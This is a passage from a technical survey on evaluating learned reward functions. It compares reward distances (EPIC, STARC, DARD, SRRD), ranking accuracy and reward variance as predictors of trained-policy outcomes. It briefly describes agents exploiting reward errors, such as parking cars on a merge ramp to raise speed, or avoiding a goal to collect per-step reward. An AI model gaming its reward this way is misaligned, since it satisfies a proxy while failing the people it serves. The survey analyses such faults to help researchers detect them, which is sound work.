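| STARC with VAL and Euclidean norms | 0.856 |
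| STARC with VAL and sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

Squaring these correlations shows that EPIC accounts for 61% of the variation in regret, and the best STARC distance in the table accounts for 76%. The choice of norm can matter more than the method. When the team kept EPIC's first step but used norms based on the largest single difference, the correlation fell to 0.052.

Evaluators more often have to compare several fairly good rewards than random ones, and this is harder because random rewards differ from each other in every possible way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) has the most discouraging evidence so far. It covers methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between the best reward of each round and the benchmark's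 own reward, which the language model never saw.

All the methods produced rewards much closer to the reference than random rewards were. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distances were about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for a fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four locomotion and reaching tasks, they were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74. But among the methods' rewards, distance had almost no correlation with the agent's benchmark score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the locomotion and reaching tasks. Over five rounds of revision on the robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly for every method.

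This result has several possible causes, some of which concern the set-up more than EPIC. The transitions came only from competent policies, the kind of coverage under which Mirage looked perfect. The benchmark scored robot-arm agents by whether they completed the task, not by the reference reward. The agents also trained for a limited time, which favored rewards that are easy to learn from. Potential shaping can make a reward easier to learn from, but EPIC is designed to ignore shaping.

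The distance and the agents' performance sometimes improve together. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reward model that scores how well a camera image matches a written goal. They used known properties of each task instead of reward labels. For example, a pole leaning 15° to the left should get the same reward as one leaning 15° to the right.

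| Task | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube | 0.296 | 0.261 |

Agents also learned faster with the fine-tuned rewards in all four tasks. Helpful shaping alone could have caused this, but it can't lower the EPIC distance, so the rewards themselves must have moved closer to the true ones on the sampled transitions. In Reach, though, the correlation rose only from 0.76 to 0.80.

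### When few transitions are available

DARD deals with meaningless reward values. Missing values are a different problem, which occurs, for example, when the evaluator has only a log of past behaviour with a reward for each recorded move. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but a log from a robot that can only step to a neighbouring cell would contain rewards for fewer than 400 of them.

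Nyanhongo and colleagues show how missing transitions affect EPIC's first step in a world with eight states. They added random potential shaping to a constant reward of 1, so the adjusted reward for any given move should be the same whatever the shaping. It was the same when every transition was recorded, but it varied with a standard deviation of 2.8 when a third were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing. The sample version of EPIC divides by the full number of transitions even when some are missing, which distorts the averages and leaves some of the shaping in place.

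The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) instead averages over states that actually follow one another in the data, and adds four more terms to cancel the shaping that this leaves behind. Its worst-case error from leftover shaping, relative to the size of the adjusted rewards, is provably a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that the data include nearly all the moves that the environment's own dynamics would produce from the states involved.

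They then used each distance to identify which of several agents a reward function came from, in seven domains that included StarCraft II and hospital records. Testing four kinds of reward in each domain gave 28 comparisons. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft II's own game score as the reward, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 65.5% for a plain Pearson distance. These tests did not measure regret, so they do not show how well the distances predict an agent's regret.

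### The simpler case of language models

A reward model scores each response as a single step, so γ is effectively 0 and VAL only subtracts the average reward of a model's responses to each prompt. This removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

Suppose a proxy scores two responses to one prompt 7 and 8, and two responses to another prompt 2 and 3. The gold model scores the first pair 1 and 2, and the second pair 5 and 6. The raw correlation is −0.90, which suggests that the proxy is almost the opposite of the gold model. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores turns both sets into −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.

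The coverage problem remains. If the evaluator samples responses from the model before training, the sample will contain hardly any of the strange responses that heavy optimisation produces. Errors in the proxy's scores for those responses will be as hard to detect as the mirage state.

### When to use a distance and when to train

Distances are most useful for screening many candidates. An evaluator with 50 learned rewards, or 50 checkpoints of one reward, can within minutes discard those that are nearly unrelated to the true reward, then train agents on the rest. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for offline evaluation when a dataset already contains true rewards. Distances are also useful where testing a half-trained agent would be dangerous, as in medicine or driving.

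If the true reward takes a lot of computation, a benchmark's designers can compare learned rewards with a substitute that is faster to compute, because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. Suppose they establish that the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward. Any learned reward at a distance of 0.10 from the substitute is then between 0.05 and 0.15 from the true reward, on the same coverage distribution. When there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of learned rewards that came from different methods or data. A large cluster is more likely to be right, but only if its members don't share the same mistake.

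EPIC suits a reward that will be reused in unknown environments, provided its values on unusual transitions are meaningful. STARC is better when the dynamics are fixed and the evaluator can estimate value functions accurately, as in a small simulated task. For a neural reward trained only on real transitions, DARD avoids most of the arbitrary values the network assigns to other transitions. SRRD is worth trying when the evaluator has only a sparse log of transitions.

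Only training will show how much true return an agent earns, whether it can learn from r̂ in a reasonable time, and which errors in r̂ it finds. Training is also the only option when the stand-in for the true reward is a win rate from human raters, because a win rate doesn't assign values to individual transitions.

If the policy score is high but the distance is large, r̂ may be wrong about situations the agent never has to face in this environment, like the choice between B and C. The evaluator should repeat the training in an altered environment. If the distance is small but the policy score is low, either training failed or the coverage distribution left out transitions that the trained agent makes. To find out which, the evaluator can add those transitions to the coverage distribution and compute the distance again. For Mirage, they would include the mirage state, and the distance would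 increase sharply.

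## Using ranking accuracy to predict the result of training

Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC need the true reward of every transition. People usually can't supply that, but they can say which of two responses or two runs they prefer, and an evaluator can count how often a learned reward ranks them the same way. This takes minutes, and most benchmarks for reward models report little besides this ranking accuracy. Its usefulness depends on how well it predicts the true return of an agent trained on the learned reward.

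### Accuracy, return correlation and Kendall's tau

Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which r̂ gives the higher score to the item people prefer. Random guessing gives 50%. Some benchmarks compare one good response with three bad ones and count a success only if the good one scores highest, so random guessing gives 25%.

When the true returns are known, as in a simulator, the evaluator can instead calculate the Pearson correlation between the true and learned returns of whole episodes. This measure reflects how much the returns differ as well as how they rank. But potential shaping can distort the correlation when episodes start in different states.

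Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which applies a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, to trajectories (complete runs of an agent). A person compares pairs of trajectories, and the evaluator checks which trajectory in each pair has the higher return under r̂. The coefficient is

τ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

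where P is the number of pairs that r̂ and the person put in the same order, Q the number they put in opposite orders, X₀ the number tied only under r̂, and Y₀ the number tied only for the person. It ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is simply twice the accuracy minus 1, so a coefficient of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the right order.

In their example, a car can arrive safely (a return of 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). Adding a slower safe trip with a return of 6 gives four trajectories and six pairs. The table shows three learned rewards. Its last column gives the true return of an agent that picks whichever of the four trajectories has the highest learned return.

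| Learned returns (fast trip, slow trip, parked, crash) | Accuracy | Return correlation | τ | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 0, −50 | 83% | 0.99 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 10, 6, −50, 0 | 83% | −0.07 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 0, −50 | 83% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 10 or 6 |

In the top row, r̂ reverses only the two safe trips, so P is 5, Q is 1 and τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. In the middle row, r̂ also reverses one pair, staying parked and crashing, so τ is the same. That mistake loses no true reward while a safe trip is available, but it would be disastrous on a day when the road is closed. For an agent with all four options, the return correlation ranks these two rewards in the wrong order because the crash dominates the calculation. In the bottom row, the tie makes X₀ equal to 1, so τ is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

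Rescaling r̂ or adding potential shaping doesn't change the coefficient, provided that the runs never end and all have the same distribution of starting states. With short clips, the potential of the final state remains in the sum, so shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair.

Muslimani and colleagues also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward function. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a small simulated task, with and without seeing the coefficient. They picked reward functions that trained good policies 41% more often when they saw it.

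### Five hundred trajectories in place of training

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the coefficient instead of training agents on their learned rewards. Their method, EARS, learns a reward without running the simulator. First, two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, jointly choose a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition. EARS then generates hypothetical trajectories by choosing random totals for these features, collects preferences between the trajectories, and uses those preferences to learn a weight for each feature.

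To evaluate r̂, the team compared how r̂ and the true reward ranked 500 trajectories from saved checkpoints of an agent trained on the true reward. They did not train agents on r̂, partly because training on such long tasks takes a lot of computation (one insulin run lasts 5,760 steps). They also argued that a large, varied set of trajectories tests how r̂ ranks all kinds of behaviour, whereas a trained policy shows only the behaviour that r̂ ranks highest. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically Ranked Policy Alignment* adds the objection that a trained policy's score depends on how well training worked as well as on the quality of the reward.

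The table compares EARS with asking a language model to write the reward function directly. Both methods used the same written description of what the stakeholder wants, in either a realistic or an unusually detailed version. For EARS, a language model used that description to label the preferences.

| Task | True reward favours | Direct, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct, detailed | EARS, detailed |
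|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin | Low cost and few deaths | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic | Speed and safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic | Speed alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did much better on the harder insulin reward, but neither method recovered the trade-off between speed and safe distances. In a separate experiment, the team labelled preferences with the true reward instead. Those results are probably a little optimistic, because the labels for invented trajectories came from a function fitted to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories used for scoring.

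If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.85 still means that about 9,400 of the 124,750 pairs are in the wrong order. The result of training depends on which pairs these are, because an agent trained on r̂ seeks the trajectories that r̂ ranks highest. Suppose r̂ ranks the worst of the 500 trajectories first and the other 499 in the correct order. Only 499 pairs are wrong, so the coefficient is 0.992, but an agent that finds the top-ranked trajectory gets the lowest true return in the set.

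The choice of trajectories makes such an error harder to find. Training on the true reward doesn't reward an agent for exploiting mistakes in r̂, so its saved stages may contain no successful exploits. In the merging task from Pan and colleagues, larger agents raised the average speed by parking cars on the ramp. If every car merges in every test trajectory, the coefficient doesn't measure how r̂ would rank parking.

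A reward function can have a high coefficient without being usable for training. One of the comparison methods in the EARS study scores whole trajectories and can't assign a reward to a single step. It has a coefficient like the others, but an agent can't be trained on it in the usual way. This is acceptable for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who wanted rewards that match the true one and were not testing whether agents learn well from them. Someone who wants to know what an agent will do needs evidence that rankings predict the outcome of training.

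### Accuracy and policy outcomes in 2024

Wen and colleagues ran the first careful test of this for language models. They trained their ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They paired each gold model with the other nine as proxies, for 90 combinations. They measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and measured the policy outcome with the normalised drop ratio.

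The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.753 for best-of-n sampling and 0.610 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Kendall's tau was 0.656 for best-of-n and 0.465 for PPO. Ignoring ties, the more accurate of two proxies therefore led to the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and about 73% of the time with PPO. PPO moves the policy further from its starting point, so its result depends more on how the proxy scores unusual responses.

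They then changed the test responses to see what would raise the correlation. Taking the responses from the model to be trained lowered the correlation for best-of-n to 0.644 and raised it slightly for PPO, to 0.648. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most predictive pairs combined a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. The PPO result fits the objection about the top of the ranking, because PPO pushes the policy towards better responses, where the proxy has to distinguish good from very good.

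Using more responses per prompt also improved the predictions. With two responses per prompt, accuracy had a correlation of 0.642 with the PPO outcome. With five, Kendall's tau between the proxy's and gold model's rankings had a correlation of 0.686. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. With the number of comparisons fixed, extra responses still improved predictions of best-of-n results, with diminishing gains, but made no significant difference for PPO.

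The test prompts should resemble the ones used in training. For best-of-n, accuracy on coding prompts had a correlation of 0.72 with results on coding, while accuracy on chat prompts had a correlation of only 0.29 with results on mathematics. For PPO, accuracy could be a poor predictor even when the categories matched. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics, perhaps because PPO trains on all the prompts together and they influence one another.

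### What accuracy would mean if errors were only noise

If a proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of any gain in proxy reward would be real, as in the formula from Gao and colleagues. Wen and colleagues calculated numerically how this share depends on accuracy over random pairs, but their integral also has a simple exact solution:

real share = sin²(180° × (accuracy − ½)).

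At a ranking accuracy of 60%, about 10% of the proxy's gain is also a gain in true reward. At 75% the share is half, and at 90% it is about 90%. An evaluator would then need only the accuracy to predict this share.

Actual proxies did not follow this rule. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell however many candidates best-of-n chose from. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those used with the first gold model. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so these proxies must have had systematic errors that showed up when best-of-n chose from more candidates.

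The correlations of 0.753 and 0.610 may also be higher than evaluators would see in practice. All ten reward models started from the same language model and differed mainly in label noise, which tends to lower accuracy on all kinds of inputs. Reward models from different developers also differ in their biases, and a bias may affect a policy far more than it affects test accuracy.

### RewardBench 2 and the importance of lineage

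In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction with a harder benchmark and many more reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones. The team mainly used previously unpublished human prompts to avoid testing on familiar material.

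RewardBench 2 used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses by a single language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Performance on those benchmarks stood in for the true reward, rather than the score from another reward model. The reward models' average RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average performance on the seven benchmarks. This is strong evidence that ranking accuracy predicts best-of-n performance, although the wide range in the reward models' quality raises the correlation, because it is easier to predict that an excellent reward model will beat a terrible one than to predict which of two good ones will do better.

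The results for PPO were very different. The team trained the same language model with 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but all reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good policies, as long as they were well matched to the policy being trained. The benchmark could rule out bad reward models but not pick the best. The team also reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, which is reasonable for someone who can check the policy during training but hides any later decline.

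Some of the highest-scoring reward models trained poor policies. These reward models had been built from a different version of the language model than the one being trained. A reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct did much worse at training a Tulu policy, even though Tulu and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a top reward model's recipe to one's own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

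### Why an accurate reward can train an agent slowly

This is partly because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using the reward variance, the variance of r̂ over the current policy's responses to a prompt. If a reward model scores three likely responses 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it may rank them perfectly and still provide almost no training signal favoring the best one.

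The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has been proven to grow at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one. Multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, so all reward models were put on a common scale before they were compared.

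The experiment used five reward models, each trained on a different mixture of responses written by the policy and responses from an existing dataset. It also used a version of the gold model that kept the same ranking but squeezed the scores together. The table shows four of the resulting rewards and the gold model.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, dataset responses |
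|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on dataset responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward worked better than the gold model, which is another way measured regret can be negative. With longer training, the gold reward under the learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

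After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including one the team designed to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Variance alone can also give a wrong prediction. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance raised its own reward the most but was too inaccurate to raise the gold reward as much as others.

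None of this affects best-of-n, which uses the reward model only to pick the highest-ranked response. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. In policy training, the best reward model can differ between language models, because the language models produce different responses and a reward model may separate some responses better than others.

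They also found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wen and colleagues that test responses needn't come from the policy, probably because the two teams introduced different errors. Reversing labels at random makes a reward model less accurate on responses from every source, so testing on any source will detect the problem. Training reward models on different sources makes each one more accurate on some sources than on others, so only testing on the policy's own responses will detect the errors that matter.

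### Errors that help

Some errors even speed up training, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show. Suppose a policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. In a simple policy that treats the responses as unrelated, training raises the score behind each response's probability at a rate of

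probability × (reward − average reward).

This is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gains over 17 times as fast because the policy produces it more often. The policy can end up producing the mediocre response almost every time, after which progress towards the excellent response is extremely slow.

Now suppose r̂ wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well. The average reward falls to −0.98, the excellent response gains at a rate of 0.020, and the mediocre one declines slightly. The policy reaches the excellent response sooner with this less accurate reward. r̂ is also not misspecified by the definition in the first section, because the same response is still optimal, but the error still counts in full against its accuracy.

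Shang and colleagues used this idea to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response in the comparison scores below the average for responses the policy already produces, since training is unlikely to make such rejected responses more common. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold standard.

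The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy, but all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. They are much weaker than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, probably because the 13 reward models differed in more than label noise. The newer figures are more realistic for an evaluator choosing between finished reward models.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

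Two reward models can also give the same labels for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing between two responses. They picked two with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks and used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following.

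| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns give the share of correct choices whose explanation missed the main reason in a reference explanation. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly prefers a kind response to a clinical one, but only because the kind one has bullet points. A policy trained on many such judgments may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

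Two reward models are too few to establish that wrong reasons caused the collapse. The measure also depends on another model, Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote or compiled the reference explanations and judged the matches, and which unsurprisingly had by far the lowest share of wrong reasons. The stronger evidence is that reward models trained to give the right reasons as well as the right labels produced better policies than those trained on labels alone. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, with no explanation to check, so the evaluator would have to vary length, formatting and content separately to find out what the score depends on.

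### High NDCG, low Spearman

The choice of statistic can make accuracy look like a much better predictor than it is. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of responses that are similar in general quality but either satisfy or violate an individual user's wishes. For the benchmark's predictions of policy outcomes, the paper reports a normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.918 for best-of-n and 0.927 for PPO, but Spearman correlations of only 0.257 and 0.371. All four figures come from rankings of six reward models.

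| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank after best-of-n | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The benchmark identified the best reward model but put the second best last. Spearman's correlation weights all places equally, so this mistake lowers it sharply. NDCG comes from research on search engines, where the top result matters most. The version used here gives the six reward models 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, from the best policy outcome to the worst. It divides each model's points by a number that grows with the model's position in the predicted ranking, from 1 for first place to 2.8 for sixth. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the highest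 possible sum.

Placing the best reward model first contributes two thirds of the maximum score. Any ranking that does this scores at least 0.90, even if the other five models are in reverse order. A random ranking scores 0.70 on average, and a completely reversed one scores 0.50. The two older benchmarks scored between 0.66 and 0.70, about the same as chance. The new one did better mainly by getting first place right, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

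The confidence intervals that Ma and colleagues give for each reward model's accuracy are narrow because each accuracy is measured on hundreds of responses. But the correlation between accuracy and policy outcome is calculated from only six data points. With six, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. These results don't show whether the benchmark is useful.

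Skywork 8B had the second-highest accuracy of the six reward models on questions about society and culture, at 72%, but training with PPO on its rewards lowered the policy's score on those questions from 0.138 to 0.022. There was no KL penalty, so the policy could move far from the responses on which the benchmark had tested the reward model.

### What to add before skipping training

Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model, unless its errors are harmless. High accuracy on suitable prompts supports using the model for best-of-n with a modest number of candidates and justifies spending money on a training run. But it doesn't show which of several good reward models will train the best policy, or that any of them will remain reliable under heavy optimisation.

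The most useful addition is to test accuracy among the responses that r̂ scores highest. An evaluator can sample several hundred responses to each prompt, keep the few with the highest scores, and ask people or a gold model to compare them. If accuracy is 80% on ordinary pairs but 50% among these, r̂ gives no useful training signal at that level. If it is below 50%, further optimisation will probably lower the true reward. Plotting gold reward against n for the same samples would show roughly where it begins to fall. For a simulated robot, the evaluator can instead collect trajectories from many different policies, including some trained briefly on r̂, and examine those with the highest learned return.

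Before using the reward model for reinforcement learning, the evaluator should also put its rewards on a common scale, measure their variance on the policy's own responses, and check that the model shares the policy's lineage and was trained on the same prompts. The evaluator can then do a few full training runs, with reward models from across the range of candidates, to test whether accuracy predicts the outcome in this setting. If it does, the evaluator has some basis for skipping the remaining runs.

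Ranking accuracy can only help to choose between rewards. It isn't measured in units of return, so it can't be converted into regret or normalised return. A reward that ranks every individual outcome correctly can also still lead an agent to take the wrong risks. Any claim about how much true reward an agent will earn requires training the agent and measuring the true reward it earns.

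## Tracing a low score to its cause

When a policy trained on r̂ gets a low score, comparing that policy with the reference policy under both r̂ and the true reward shows whether training failed or r̂ is wrong. If an agent trained from scratch on r̂ fails where the agent trained alongside r̂ did well, the likely cause is poor data coverage. Several other faults can make r̂ wrong, and each tends to produce different symptoms.

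| Fault in r̂ | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model of people's preferences | More preferences stop helping | Relabel the same clips using the true reward and learn again |
| Arbitrary constant at every step | The agent avoids finishing the task, or finishes too soon | Add a constant to r̂ and recompute the best policy |
| Wrong value placed on risks | Outcomes are in the right order, but the agent chooses badly where chance matters | Compare each action's expected reward under r̂ and r |
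| Spurious feature | The score falls when the environment changes | Change only that feature and retrain |
| Wrong model of the demonstrator | More demonstrations stop helping | Simulate demonstrators whose reward is known |
| A few over-rewarded transitions | The agent keeps repeating one bad behaviour | Correct those transitions and retrain |

### What people judge in a clip

Most preference learning assumes that people compare the sum of the rewards inside each clip, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. As described earlier, they proposed in 2022 that people compare regret instead. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

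V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)),

where V* is the best return available from a state. The probability of preferring the first clip still follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but with minus the regret in place of the partial return.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips both begin five steps from the goal and last two steps. The robot walks towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people choose each clip 50% of the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what most people would do.

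To compare the models on real people, the team needed to know what its participants wanted, so it taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid and told them to maximise profit in dollars. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. This removes the usual doubt about whether the hidden reward matches what the labellers care about.

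The team dropped 58 of the 143 participants who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences between three-move clips. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, a standard most of the original participants did not meet.

The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted them well. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are equivalent to typically giving people's actual choices a probability of about 56%, 54% and 50%. The team deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree, which makes the models easier to tell apart, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

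### How much the preference model matters for the score

Better preference prediction is only useful if it leads to a better policy. Knox and colleagues tested whether it does on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks with synthetic preferences. Each model labelled the same clips by its own rule and learned a reward from those labels. The table shows the number of tasks in which each model's resulting policy was near-optimal, meaning a normalised return above 0.9.

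| Preferences | Regret model | Partial-return model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The difference at three preferences could be due to chance, but the later differences are statistically significant. The team computed each policy directly, and each model learned from labels that followed its own assumptions exactly, so neither poor policy training nor a mismatch between labels and model can explain the failures. Regret labels contain more information about which actions are best.

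With the human preferences, the choice of model mattered less. Both models always produced near-optimal policies when trained on about 180 or more preferences. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often.

Switching to the regret model also has risks. In another synthetic test, the team gave each model labels that the other had generated. The partial-return model performed better with regret labels than the regret model did with partial-return labels. The regret model also takes more computation, since computing regret requires the optimal values under a reward that changes during learning. The team approximated these values from a set of policies prepared beforehand.

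An evaluator with a stand-in for the true reward can check for this fault by relabelling the same pairs of clips with the stand-in. If the relabelled data produce a good policy and the human labels don't, people's choices don't fit the assumed model. If both fail, the problem is more likely the choice of clips. Longer clips may help in either case, because they show more of an action's consequences. In the synthetic tests, the partial-return model improved as clips grew from 1 step to 20, and with noiseless labels it was about as good as the regret model at 20 steps.

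### A constant that makes an agent avoid its goal

Under the partial-return model, some clips can't produce a good reward no matter how many labels people provide. Comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the zero point of r̂ (as noted in the first section), so r̂ may be correct except for a constant error, such as an extra 2 points at every step.

The extra points are harmless if every run has the same length, but if the agent can end the run by reaching a goal, the extra points can make avoiding the goal the best strategy. A robot that starts three steps from the goal and loses 1 point per step has a best return of −3. With 2 extra points per step, it gains 1 point per step instead, so it earns 3 by going straight to the goal and an unlimited amount by staying away forever. If it stays away, its true return is as low as the task allows.

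This happened with the human preferences in the delivery task. The first 1,437 preferences that Knox and colleagues collected contained no clips that ended early. The partial-return model learned a reward whose best policy had a normalised return of −12.7, far worse than random, while the regret model scored 0.999 with the same data. The partial-return model reached near-optimal performance after the team added more preferences, including some between clips that ended at different times. When they removed only the pairs with early endings from the full dataset, the partial-return model's score fell back to −12.7.

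Clips that end early solve the problem because the steps after the end have a fixed reward of 0. If a person prefers a clip that finishes after one step to one that finishes after three, the extra steps must have negative reward. This assumes that people see the time after the end as worth nothing, which someone who thinks the van could start another delivery might not.

Many researchers avoid the issue by making every run the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. Others fix the constant added to r̂ by convention, for example by giving r̂ an average of zero. In a task that can end early, that convention may create the fault, because some ordinary steps must then have positive reward and the agent may be able to repeat them forever. An evaluator can check for this by adding a range of constants to r̂. If small changes switch the best policy between finishing and never finishing, the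 score reflects an arbitrary choice more than the human feedback.

Language models that answer one prompt at a time don't have this problem, because adding a reward term that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy under a KL penalty (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Pointwise or Pairwise*).

### A reward that ranks every outcome correctly

A preference model is identifiable if unlimited data from it always determine the set of optimal policies. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The partial-return model isn't, partly because of the undetermined constant and partly because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

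In their example, an agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives 0. The risky one gives +11 or −10 with equal probability, which averages 0.5, so an ideal agent takes the risk. Suppose a learned reward gives +9 instead of +11 for winning and is otherwise correct.

| | Win | Safe | Lose | Average of the risky action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 11 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | Risky |
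| Learned reward | 9 | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | Safe |

Both rewards put winning first, safety second and losing last, so r̂ has perfect ranking accuracy. But an agent trained on it plays safe and earns 0, for a regret of 0.5. A random policy takes the risk half the time and earns 0.25. The normalised return is therefore

(0 − 0.25) / (0.5 − 0.25) = −1.

The safe action is in fact the worst policy available, so the range-normalised regret is 1, the maximum.

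If people always prefer the better outcome, no number of comparisons between outcomes can correct this mistake. Noise in the labels helps in principle, because people choose the worse outcome more often when the two are close in value. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person would choose safety over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Distinguishing these values would take tens of thousands of comparisons of a single pair, and people's mistakes would have to follow the formula precisely.

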